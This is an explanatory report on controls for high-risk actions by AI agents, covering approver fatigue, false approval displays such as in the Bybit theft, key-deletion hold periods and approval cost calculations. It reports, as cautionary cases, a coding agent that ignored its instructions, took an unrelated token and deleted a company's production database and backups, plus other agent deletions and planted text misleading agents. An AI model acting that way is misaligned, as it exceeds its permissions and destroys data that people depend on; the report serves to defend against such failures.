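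Hossain and colleagues separately tested an automatic gate, with no people involved. The gate recorded where each file's contents came from and blocked any action that would break the user's instructions or had an incomplete history. With one small language model as the agent, harmful actions went through in 52 of 120 attacked runs without the gate and in 6 with it. With another, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the gate, completed legitimate tasks also fell, from 104 to 100 of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

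These results don't show that the gate is better than the reviewers, because the two tests used different cases. The gate also needs a complete record. When some events were missing, legitimate completion fell to 76.7% because the gate blocked whatever it could not trace. The new display depends on the same record, so if the software fails to trace the raw rows into report.csv, the reviewer's screen won't show that the file contains them.

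### One bad request every five days

In the volunteers' test, half the requests were bad. An approver at work might see 200 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is bad, or about one every five days. Someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time and may go months before anyone discovers a mistake.

Over a year of 250 working days, this approver sees 50,000 requests, 50 of them bad. If they refuse bad requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they stop about seven and approve 43. Suppose they also refuse 3% of the good ones, roughly the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse. They would then refuse about 1,500 harmless requests, and only about one refusal in 220 would stop anything bad. The approver learns from experience that saying no is nearly always a mistake. Reading 200 requests carefully would also take almost two hours a day,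 at the 33 seconds each that reviewers took with the best display.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. It compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The reviewer with five requests has time to read each one, but the reviewer with five hundred will probably approve a malicious action deep in the queue by reflex. Attackers could exploit this by flooding an approver with harmless requests before sending a malicious one.

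Fewer bad requests could get through if software checked all 200 requests and referred only the suspicious ones to a person. With the 89% detection rate from Anthropic's test and the 0.4% rate at which its classifier wrongly blocked its staff's harmless actions, the approver would see about one request a day, and nearly one in five of those would be bad. The two rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. Five or six bad requests a year would run without any person seeing them. But even if the approver wrongly released a quarter of the bad ones they saw, about 17 in total would get through in a year instead of 43.

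### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 Bybit, then the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, set out to move ether from an offline cold wallet to a wallet for everyday use. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls the transfer routine. The approvers had no flood of prompts to deal with. The cold wallet was a Safe account, in which code on the blockchain counts the approvers' signatures. According to the security firm Cyfrin, it needed three of six signers, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last.

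Zhou wrote in a post reproduced in BitPinas' *[Update] Bybit Hack Update Timeline* that all the signers saw the correct destination address on a page that appeared to come from Safe, but the message they signed changed the wallet's rules and gave the thief control of everything in it. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. Fortune (2025) reported almost $1.5 billion and called the theft the biggest in the industry's history.

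The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used that access to disguise the transaction, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation. Bybit said outside investigators had found no sign that its own systems were broken into. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Every part of the approval process that a computer could check had worked. Three authorised people signed with genuine keys, and the blockchain correctly counted three valid signatures. Each signature covered one exact action, but it was the wrong action. A check for approvals revoked before execution would not have helped, because nobody had changed their mind. European payment codes tied to an amount and payee would have the same weakness if the payer's screen showed the wrong details.

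Zhou said he had checked the website's address and the destination but, as Cyfrin quotes him, "didn't check fully". A more careful check might have saved the money, but all three signers expected a routine transfer and saw a page that described one, so the second and third had little reason to check more carefully than the first. No AI agent took part in the theft, but if an agent writes the description of its own request, approvers depend on that description just as Bybit's signers depended on the web page.

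### Three approvers and one false display

Suppose each of three approvers has a 10% chance of missing a bad request. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now add a 2% chance that a bad request comes with a false display that fools everyone. The chance that all three miss it becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%

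That is 21 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the display.

| Approvers | All miss it, with independent mistakes | All miss it, with a 2% chance of a shared false display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

As with key holders, adding two more approvers barely lowers the risk. Giving one of the three a separate, truthful display lowers it far more. If that person still misses 10% of bad requests, the risk becomes 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.3%.

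Different reviewers can make the same mistakes even when no attacker is involved. In Anthropic's test, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16, based on their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Approvers in the same office probably share more mistakes than that, since they have the same deadline and colleagues, and each may assume that somebody else has read the details.

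### Building the description from the action

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent, or anyone else, from supplying the description. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet specification by the founder of a company in this field, requires the approver's signing program to build its display from the same data that the signature will cover. If the data orders a payment of $2.4 million, the program takes the displayed amount from that order. For high-value actions, the approval policy also fixes the layout of the display, so nobody can leave out the account number.

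The agent may add a reason of up to 280 characters. Planted text could reach the approver through this reason, so the program must show it as plain text, keep it separate from the facts and label it as the agent's unverified claim. Software must never relax a rule because the agent gave a good reason.

Hossain and colleagues' results support part of this design. Adding the exact tool, file and recipient coincided with a drop in bad approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%. But every display in their study was truthful, so the study did not test whether people would notice a false one. Schrock has checked parts of the protocol with mathematical models but reports no trial with approvers. Schrock also acknowledges that a signature cannot prove what was on the screen. If an attacker controls the program that draws the display, a rule about how it should work gives no protection.

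### A separate device and a readable format

A separate device makes that attack harder, because the attacker has to compromise the device as well. Ganesan's untested design, for instance, sends a summary of the action to the approver's phone. But three approvers with three phones will all see the same false description if the phones load it from the same server.

For actions above a set value, Schrock therefore requires a second display that the company running the approval service did not write. For example, a bank could send the approver's phone the amount and payee it has received. At Bybit, a device that independently worked out what the message would do could have warned the signers that they were about to hand over the wallet.

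That would work only if the device could describe the effect in words. Many signing devices can't interpret the data they receive, so they show a hash or a long string of characters. An approver can compare that string with another copy, as the officers do at the DNS root key ceremony, but can't tell from it what the action will do. A readable signing format labels each part of the request so that the device can display something like "give control of this wallet to another account". The labels have to come from a source the attacker can't edit, or the attacker could falsify them too.

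The best evidence for readable formats is indirect. In Li and colleagues' study, warnings helped much more when people could easily check the facts, and a readable display makes checking easier. These studies did not test whether approvers would stop a disguised transfer on a separate device with a readable display, though that experiment would be fairly easy to run.

### Checking different facts

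Approvers are also less likely to make the same mistake if they check different things. For a large payment to a new supplier, one person could make the usual call-back to the supplier, a second could compare the amount with the purchase order in the accounting system, and a third could read the payee and amount in the bank's own app. The third might miss a forged invoice, but the first would probably catch it on the phone. A false display could also fool the third, but it would not alter the purchase order.

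One of the checks can be a program. The security company Check Point Research says its monitoring software classed the Bybit transaction as a critical attack in real time. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and an alarm about a transaction already on the blockchain comes too late to recall the money. The check would be more useful if it ran before the last signature and could block the transaction. A simple rule could, for instance, allow transfers from this wallet to the company's everyday wallet but block changes to the wallet's controls, regardless of what anyone's screen shows.

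If approvers split up the facts and only one checks the account number, nobody else will catch that person's mistake. It is better to have two people check the most dangerous detail, usually who receives the money or control, against different sources.

### Measuring attention

In the month after the theft, Bybit completed nine security audits and introduced more than 50 new measures, according to its *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security*. Audits can find weak systems, but they provide little evidence of whether the next signer will read the screen.

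Schrock recommends measuring that directly. An organisation can record how long approvers take and how often they refuse. Approvals that regularly take two seconds are a sign that nobody is reading. Refusals are harder to interpret, because an approval step with no refusals may be useless or may come after a very good filter. To find out which, the organisation can run occasional drills, with the approvers' general consent, in which it sends a request whose display doesn't match the action and counts how many people notice. As in Anthropic's test, approving the fake request must have no effect.

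Drills may also keep approvers alert, though the evidence is thin. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw their results halfway through the study. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before that and 18 of 35 after, though practice could account for some of the improvement. Attention dropped quickly after a single correct task, which suggests that an annual drill would do little. With one drill each working day, the approver with 200 requests would see about six bad ones a week instead of one. The organisation would also get around 250 measurements a year, enough to notice if the approver had stopped reading.

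## Key destruction and other deletions

A company that destroys an encryption key loses everything encrypted with it, including the backups. The main cloud services wait days or weeks before destroying a key, which gives the company time to correct a mistake if somebody notices it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database through a route that had no such delay.

### Why the backups go too

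A backup of an encrypted file is a copy of the encrypted data, so reading it takes the same key. If a company keeps five copies in three countries, one request to destroy the key could make all of them unreadable.

Cloud services usually arrange keys in two levels. A storage service encrypts each file or disk with a separate data key. A key management service encrypts that data key with a master key, and the storage service keeps the encrypted data key next to the file. A single master key can therefore protect millions of files.

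It is hard to find out how much data a master key protects. Amazon's cloud key management service, AWS KMS, does not record how many pieces of data a key has encrypted, so someone who has to approve a key's deletion must work that out from past usage.

A spare copy of a deleted key does not always make the data recoverable. AWS KMS customers can generate a key themselves and import it. If they later delete an imported symmetric encryption key, importing the same key again does not recover the data, because AWS ties each encrypted item to the original key's record. Google's service does allow recovery by re-import.

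### Destroying a key on purpose

Companies sometimes destroy a key in order to erase data. Suppose a customer leaves and asks a company to erase their records, which are also in several backups and on old tapes. Finding every copy could take weeks. If the company encrypted that customer's records with a separate key, it can destroy the key and make every copy unreadable at once. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure or crypto-shredding. Cloudaware's *[KMS.3] AWS KMS keys should not be deleted unintentionally*, which describes a check for accidental deletions, advises re-encrypting data before deleting its key, with cryptographic erasure as the only exception.

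An agent's request to destroy a key may be right or disastrous, and the approver cannot tell which from the request alone. The approver has to know what data the key protects and whether anyone still needs it. Using a separate key for each customer makes this easier to determine and limits a mistake to one customer's records.

Erasure fails if a copy of the key survives. AWS does not remove keys from the backups of a customer's own HSMs, so the customer has to delete those backups too.

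### Disabling, revoking, rotating and destroying

People use these four words loosely, and an agent that picks the wrong one can lose data or leave a thief with access.

| Operation | What happens | Old encrypted data | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | The service refuses to use the key | Unreadable until someone re-enables the key | Yes |
| Revoking | Other systems should stop accepting a certificate or token | Unaffected | Usually not, but the owner can issue a replacement |
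| Rotating | A new key takes over for new data, and the old one remains | Still readable with the old key | Yes |
| Destroying | The service erases the key | Unreadable for good | Only during a hold period |

Suppose an engineer rotates a master key and tells an agent to get rid of the old one. The engineer may only want to stop using the old key to encrypt new files. If the agent destroys it instead, new files will work normally, but any older files that haven't been re-encrypted will be unreadable.

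### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder described the deletion about 30 hours later (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). One accepted request removed both the data and the backups, as destroying an encryption key would, although no key was involved.

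On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. The agent used the token to send a single volumeDelete request, and Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

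Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest other backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway and Crane agree about the request but not about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that the page for creating them did not make this option obvious, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because none of the three kinds Abdelwahab describes separates permission to change a domain from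 permission to delete a volume. A token limited to the production environment could still have been used to delete the production volume.

Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The old API route had also deleted the backups' records, so the backups looked unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps a separate set of off-site backups for disasters. Crane posted before the recovery, which may be why some later accounts describe the loss as permanent. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly calls the token an AWS key, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, although Anthropic only supplied the model.

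Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the reply as a confession. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for an action whatever led to it. It matters more that the agent sent the request even though its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

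Crane wants API providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead chose a hold period, and within about a week it extended its dashboard's existing 48-hour delay on deletions to the API (Railway, 2026). Even a one-hour hold would probably have limited the damage to a short outage, because Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes.

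Holds cause some inconvenience. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a thread on Railway's forum, a user could not reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards their storage limit and they could not delete it early. An early-deletion button would have helped, but an agent with the user's token could probably have used it too.

### Other deletions by agents

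PocketOS was lucky that its hosting company had another copy. In October 2026, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of editing work. As at PocketOS, the agent could reach the only working copy of data that people would soon need.

For the security company Cyera's study *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from sources including incident databases, press reports and discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker, and classify 65 incidents as deletions of data or code.

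These figures come from a vendor and are not quite consistent. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which total 218 rather than 188. Elsewhere Halamish and Tokarev define the 188 differently, as cases involving production environments. They also say that PocketOS permanently lost some data, contrary to Railway's account.

The study found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. More companies were using coding agents by then, but more people were also looking for such stories. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the count without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely, but it does show that the PocketOS incident was not isolated. In another case from the study, a user reported that Claude Code had deleted much of a Windows drive, including applications and personal files, during a session left unattended for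 about 40 minutes.

### Hold periods for cloud keys

The three largest cloud companies all impose a waiting period between a request to delete a key and the moment the key is destroyed. They differ on who sets the length of that period and whether anyone can shorten it.

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold period | 7 to 30 days | 1 to 120 days | 7 to 90 days |
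| Default | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| When the length is set | With each deletion request | When someone creates the key | When someone creates the vault |
| Who can cancel | Normally key administrators | Anyone with permission to restore keys | Anyone with permission to recover keys |
| Can someone end it early? | No | No | Yes, unless purge protection is on |

At AWS, whoever requests the deletion chooses the waiting period, so a misled agent could choose seven days. Google Cloud protects better against this because the waiting period is fixed once the key exists, according to its *Key version states*. An agent that creates keys could still give them a one-day waiting period, or none at all if the keys are import-only. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes a policy that organisations can use to enforce a longer minimum.

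Azure has the longest default recovery period for deleted keys, but also the easiest way around it. A deleted key remains recoverable during this period, and Microsoft does not let customers switch this feature off once it is on. But someone with permission to purge the deleted key can destroy it immediately, so an agent with both delete and purge permissions needs only two requests to destroy a key.

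Purge protection blocks that route. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* says that nobody, including Microsoft, can override it before the hold ends. It is off by default, although many Azure services require it before they use a key from the vault. A company should switch it on for any vault that an agent can reach. The main disadvantage is that the company can't speed up a deletion it intends.

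None of these holds adds a second decision-maker. According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion* (2026), anyone with full administrator access can already schedule and cancel a deletion. If an agent has that access and nobody else is watching, the key will be deleted when the hold ends.

### When nobody notices in time

While a key awaits deletion, AWS KMS rejects requests to use it, so a program that needs the key will normally fail and somebody will investigate. The customer can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key. However, three kinds of data can go through the waiting period without producing an error.

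A 30-day hold on deletion is too short for an archive that auditors ask for once a year, because it covers less than a tenth of the time between their visits.

A server may also keep working because it unlocked its data key before the deletion request. Suppose an agent schedules the master key's deletion with a seven-day hold, and the server next restarts on the tenth day. The server will be unable to unlock its data key again without the deleted master key, so its disk will be unreadable.

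The last kind involves public keys. A backup program may encrypt each night's backup with a downloaded public key, while the matching private key stays at AWS. If an agent deletes the private key, the program will keep making backups that nobody can read. AWS warns that its alarms cannot detect this, because the program never contacts AWS's key service.

Google recommends disabling a key before destroying it, and watching the logs until they show that nothing needs it. If a process runs every quarter, the key should stay disabled until that process has finished successfully. By the same reasoning, a key for a yearly audit should stay disabled for more than a year before anyone schedules its destruction. The expense of keeping a disabled key is very small compared with the harm of losing an archive.

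Usage records help, but they don't yet go back far enough. AWS now shows when each key was last used and lets customers block the deletion of recently used keys. In most regions, these records begin on 23 April 2026. Suppose that in December 2026 a company tells an agent to reduce its cloud bill by deleting unused keys. A key last used for an audit in March has no recorded use, so in the records it looks the same as one that nobody has needed for years.

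### Multi-party approval at AWS

AWS offers a ready-made multi-party approval service, but in May 2026 it could not protect the deletion of KMS keys. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists operations from only two services. In AWS Backup, a team can control who gets access to specially isolated backups. In AWS Payment Cryptography, a team can control the import of root certificates, which determine whose keys the service will trust.

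AWS describes an approval process for payment keys in which the service notifies an approval team when someone requests a protected operation. Team members vote on a separate website, and the operation goes ahead once enough of them approve. If they refuse or the time runs out, the requester must start again. The team must also approve any removal of its control, so a single administrator cannot switch off the protection and then act alone.

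Until February 2026, an administrator of the company's login system could get around this by resetting the approvers' passwords and voting in their place. AWS (2026) now emails each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes. An administrator who also runs the company's email could presumably still read the codes.

For deletions, the service is more useful for recovering data than for preventing its loss. If an attacker takes over the account that owns the backups, the owner may be locked out of them even though they are intact. AWS lets the approval team grant access to them from another account, but restoring encrypted backups still requires their key.

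A company that wants several people to approve the deletion of a KMS key has to build the approval check itself. It can take the deletion permission away from people and agents and give it to a small program that checks for the approvals before deleting a key. It also has to restrict any administrator account that could bypass the program.

### Losing a threshold key

Threshold custody makes a key harder to misuse, but the holders can also lose the key by losing their shares. A *t*-of-*n* key needs *t* shares, so it is permanently lost once *n* − *t* + 1 shares are lost. For example, a 3-of-5 key remains usable after two shares are lost but not after three, and a 5-of-5 key is lost if any one share is.

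Suppose each of five shares has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, independently of the others. A 5-of-5 key survives only if all five shares do, so the chance of losing it is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%

For a 3-of-5 key the chance is about 0.1%, the same as the earlier figure for a thief who needs three shares. The table compares the two risks, again with a 5% chance of theft for each share.

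| Key | Lost shares that destroy it | Thief gets enough shares | Owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Measures that make a key harder to steal also make it easier to lose, and which risk matters more depends on the key. If a company loses a key that signs software, it can create a new one and get customers to trust it. This is slow and embarrassing, but old signatures remain valid. If it loses the key to an archive, the archive becomes permanently unreadable. Losing the key to a blockchain account usually leaves the money visible to everyone but impossible to spend. A 5-of-5 arrangement is therefore a poor choice for archives and blockchain accounts unless each holder has a backup of their share. If each backup also has an independent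 5% chance of loss, the yearly risk of losing a 5-of-5 key falls from 23% to about 1.2%, though each backup also gives thieves another copy to target.

Losses also build up unnoticed, because a 3-of-5 key works normally with two shares missing. If nobody checks for five years, the chance that at least three shares are lost rises to about 8%. If the holders check every year and replace any missing shares, the risk over five years is about 0.6%. The check can be as simple as having the holders sign test messages in different combinations until everyone has taken part.

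These figures again assume independent losses. Three holders might each encrypt their share with the same cloud-hosted master key, perhaps because one administrator set up all three machines. An agent that deleted that master key would destroy three shares with one request, and the 3-of-5 key would be lost because only two shares would remain.

Holders can also destroy the key, deliberately or by accident. Any three holders of a 3-of-5 key can destroy it by deleting their shares from their own machines, without asking any service and usually without a delay. If the key is 5-of-5, an agent that holds one share could destroy the key alone by deleting that share after mistaking it for an old file.

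### A separate quorum, a hold and a veto

The people who sign payments with a key may not be the right people to decide whether to destroy it. They know about suppliers and amounts, but may not know that a finance archive depends on the same key. An administrator also doesn't need their signatures to delete a master key, because deleting it doesn't involve using it. Destruction therefore needs its own list of approvers. One should be responsible for the data, and another should know how long the law requires the company to keep it. Google warns that destroying a key too early can breach such requirements.

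A hold period gives other people time to find evidence that the approvers lacked, for example, if they all trusted a report that the key was unused. During the hold, the company should notify every team whose systems have used the key. It should base the notice on the key service's records rather than the agent's explanation.

Any one of those teams should be able to stop the deletion. Suppose ten people receive the notice and each has only a 30% chance of realising that they need the key. If they act independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Under a majority rule, the one person who remembers the audit archive would have to persuade five others first. A single veto makes sense because a mistaken veto usually only delays the deletion, whereas destroying the key by mistake can mean losing the whole archive.

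Cancelling a key's deletion should not automatically put the key back into use. AWS's *Cancel key deletion* explains that the key stays disabled after cancellation until someone enables it, which is sensible if the deletion was scheduled because of a suspected theft.

A veto can also be abused or forgotten. If a customer is legally entitled to erasure, one cautious employee shouldn't be able to postpone it forever. A veto should suspend the deletion and refer the decision to a named senior person, who has to decide by a deadline. The key can stay disabled in the meantime if nothing else depends on it.

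The same procedure works for threshold keys if the holders keep their shares until the hold ends. They should then delete all the shares and every backup. Deleting three shares of a 3-of-5 key would be enough in principle, but only if no copies of those three remain.

### Fast disabling and slow destruction

Delays and extra approvals are dangerous when someone has stolen a credential. Railway had this problem six months after the PocketOS deletion, when an attacker entered its systems at 07:28 UTC on 20 October 2026. Its engineers noticed at 13:58. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Such settings often include database passwords and keys for paid AI services.

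Datta (2026) reported in *Railway's security incident* that Railway invalidated API and project tokens created before the incident and asked AI companies to revoke their customers' keys. A 48-hour hold on those steps would have given the attacker two more days to use the credentials. Datta also warned customers of one database service that creating a new password does not disable the old one, so a stolen password would still work.

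Disabling a key and destroying it should have different rules. One person on duty should be able to disable a key immediately, and so should monitoring software or an agent that detects suspicious use. Nobody should be able to destroy a key quickly. Destruction isn't urgent once a key is disabled, because the key service already rejects every request to use it. If a thief has copied the key itself, destroying the owner's copy does not affect the thief's, and it may stop the owner from reading their own data.

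After disabling a stolen encryption key, the company should re-enable it under tight restrictions, just long enough to re-encrypt the data with a new key. It can then disable the old key again and schedule its destruction with the full hold. Re-encryption protects the stored data from then on, but not anything the thief has already copied.

Disabling a key can still do serious harm. A misled agent that disables a payment system's key could stop a company's sales until someone re-enables it. The agent should therefore be able to disable only one or two keys before a person has to take over, and each time it disables one, whoever is on duty should be alerted. That person can re-enable a key after a false alarm, but the agent shouldn't be able to, because planted text could make it restore a key that somebody had disabled for good reason.

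AWS's new control, meant to prevent accidents, can stop people from disabling recently used keys as well as deleting them. A key that an attacker is using has been used recently, so the control would also stop a company from disabling that key to cut off the attacker. Companies should apply the control only to deletion.

A threshold key cannot be disabled from one central place. If a thief has one or two shares of a 3-of-5 key, the honest holders can refuse to sign while they issue new shares. If the thief has three, he can sign without them, and the company has to get the receiving systems to reject the key, for instance by revoking its certificate. On a blockchain, the remaining option is usually to move the money before the thief does. The company should prepare and approve that transfer in advance, using an address that the same thief cannot control.

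## Which control each action warrants

A single approval process would not suit every high-risk action, because some are urgent and others leave time for careful review. A company can take a month to decide whether to destroy a disabled key, but a website whose certificate expires tonight needs a new one today.

### Where the four actions differ

The table describes typical cases. Frequency in particular varies between companies.

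| | Production deployment | Certificate issuance | Treasury transfer | Key destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Usually by rollback, except for deleted data and anything already sent | Revocation, which many programs ignore | Depends on the payment system, and often on the recipient | None after the hold period |
| Spread | A few test machines, or every customer | One service, or every name an intermediate may certify | One payment, or the whole balance if repeated | Everything the key protects, including backups |
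| Time to detection | Minutes for a crash, months for a backdoor | Hours if someone watches the public logs, otherwise unpredictable | Until someone next checks the statement | Minutes for a live system, a year for an archive |
| Frequency | Many a day | Dozens a day | Hundreds a month | A few a year |
| Ease of verification | Hard, because faults hide in the code | Easy, because a few fields matter | Fairly easy, with a phone call | Hard, because the request does not show what depends on the key |
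| Harm of delay | High for security fixes, otherwise low | High for renewals, low for a new intermediate | Low for most invoices | Very low once the key is disabled |

The largest differences are in how each action can be verified and how long it can wait. A certificate renewal cannot wait long, but a program can check it better than a person can. An approver learns almost nothing from a request to destroy a key, but the company has weeks to find out what depends on that key.

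Human approval is most useful for a payment to a new supplier, because the approver can make one phone call to get evidence that did not come through the agent or its inbox. It adds less to an ordinary software release. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most hidden defects even without a time limit, whereas releasing to a few machines first can expose a crash within minutes. The same potential loss of $1 million might therefore warrant a phone call for a transfer, a staged rollout for a release and a month's hold for a key.

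### When an approval pays for itself

An added approval is worth its cost when:

p × r × L > labour + delay

Here *p* is the chance that the request is bad, *r* is the reduction in the chance of missing a bad request, and *L* is the unrecoverable loss.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is bad, an approver would catch 90% of the bad ones, and each approval costs $150 in labour and delay. For an irreversible $20 million transfer, the expected saving is 0.0001 × 0.9 × $20,000,000 = $1,800, so the approval is worth its cost. For a release that could lose $5,000, the expected saving is only 45 cents, far less than the $150 the approval costs.

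The assumed detection rate of 90% is generous. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The table shows the smallest loss for which a $150 approval pays for itself at each of these rates.

| Chance that the request is bad | Approver catches 90% | Approver catches 13.6% | Approver catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.7 million | $11 million | $30 million |
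| 1 in 500 | $83,000 | $550,000 | $1.5 million |

A treasurer reviewing one large transfer should have a higher detection rate than a tester clicking through coding prompts. But that rate may fall towards 5% if the treasurer also has to approve hundreds of small requests. Requiring approval for the $20 million transfer would then save only $100 on average, less than the approval costs. Each approval required for a $5,000 release wastes more than $150, because it also weakens the check on the transfer.

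The cost of requiring approval should include the cost of refusing good requests. If the approver refuses 3% of good requests and each refusal costs $1,000 to sort out, this adds about $30 to the average cost of reviewing a request.

### Uncertain odds and linked requests

A company cannot quickly establish that only one request in 10,000 is bad. If its last 3,000 payments were all good, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is bad. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 payments, all good, or more than four years at 600 a month. The company would also be counting any undiscovered fraud as a good payment.

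It is easier to calculate how likely an action must be to go wrong for an approval to break even, then ask whether the real chance is likely to be higher. If the approver catches 90% of problems, the break-even chance is about one in 120,000 for the $20 million transfer and one in 30 for the $5,000 release. In the FCA's data, about one change in 60 caused an incident, which is below the break-even chance for the release, so even a fairly unreliable release process would not justify the second approval.

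An average rate also doesn't show which requests are more likely to be bad. Suppose all of a company's bad payments are among the 5% with new bank details or some other irregularity. An overall rate of one in 10,000 then means one in 500 among the irregular payments. Approval is worth its cost for irregular payments when the potential loss is above $83,000, but never for the other 95% of payments.

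Attackers can change both *p* and *r*. They can lower *r* by flooding reviewers with harmless requests, a tactic Stephen T raised in a Financial Stability Board consultation. They can also learn the approval threshold and stay just below it. Checking a random sample of requests below the threshold would make that riskier.

A company should apply the rule to the running total of linked requests as well as to each request. Each of the forty $9,900 transfers in the earlier example would justify less than a dollar of an approver's time, but together they move $396,000, and if one is part of an attack, the others probably are too. Forty such transfers in an afternoon are also far more suspicious than one. If one in 100 such bursts were an attack, reviewing the whole burst once would save about $3,560 on average. The rule should also cover everything a request makes possible. For a new payee, *L*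 includes every payment the agent could send to that account before anyone notices.

### Harm to outsiders and ruinous losses

A company that counts only its own losses will ask for too few approvals. Suppose the release that could cost it $5,000 could also cost 10,000 customers $200 each. Counting the customers' $2 million raises the expected saving from 45 cents to about $180, enough to justify the approval. Foveal Risk Advisory made a similar point in the FSB consultation. It objected that the draft treated oversight as an internal matter and neglected what happens to consumers when an agent affects their payment rights.

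Some harms to outsiders, such as the exposure of private messages after the DigiNotar breach, have no sensible price. For these, a firm rule is better than a calculation with an invented value for *L*.

The calculation also fails for losses that would end the company, because an average over many years is irrelevant if the company goes bankrupt early on. Suppose a company makes 500 transfers a year, each large enough to ruin it, and one in 10,000 is bad. Without approval, the chance of ruin over ten years is about 39%. An approver who catches 90% of the bad transfers lowers it to about 5%, which is still far too high.

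To get the ten-year risk down to one in 1,000, the approvers together must miss no more than one bad request in 500. Three independent approvers who each miss 10% of bad requests would achieve this. But if there is a 2% chance that a false display fools everyone, no number of approvers relying on that display would be enough. The company would do better to keep most of its money in an account that the agent's requests cannot reach.

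### From one approver to several

Catching honest mistakes is a weak reason to add a second approver, even for the $20 million transfer. If the first approver misses 10% of bad requests and an independent second approver lowers the miss rate to 1%, the second saves $180 on average and costs $150. The shared false display would reduce the saving to about $176, but giving the second approver a separate, truthful display would raise it to $212. A third approver using the first approver's display would save only about $18.

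Insider risk is a much stronger reason to require a second approver. Suppose the sole approver handles 50 such transfers a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of trying to steal one. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, or $400 a transfer, and more careful reading by the same person would not reduce it. The second approver must be someone the first cannot appoint or instruct. The person who set the agent's task should not be the only approver, because they could write a bad request and then approve it.

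A company should also require several approvers for actions where one person's mistake would be intolerable at any plausible *p*, such as creating a new intermediate certificate authority or destroying an archive's only key.

### From several approvers to threshold custody

Adding approvers does not protect against an attacker who can bypass the software that counts them. If there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker takes over that software and steals $20 million, the expected loss from this attack is $200,000 a year, whether there are two approvers or ten. Threshold custody is worth considering when the action needs a signature and the approval software or its administrator may be compromised, provided the holders of the key shares are independent and read what they sign. Counted signatures remain the simpler choice if the company controls the receiving system and someone other than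 the approval software's administrator runs it.

The table applies these tests to the four actions.

| | Software alone | One person | Several people | Threshold custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Staged release with a working rollback | Deleting old data, or publishing a package | Changing the release pipeline | Signing software that customers' devices verify |
| Certificates | Short-lived certificate for a listed service | Code-signing certificate, or a wildcard for the main domain | New intermediate | Root key, if one administrator could otherwise misuse it |
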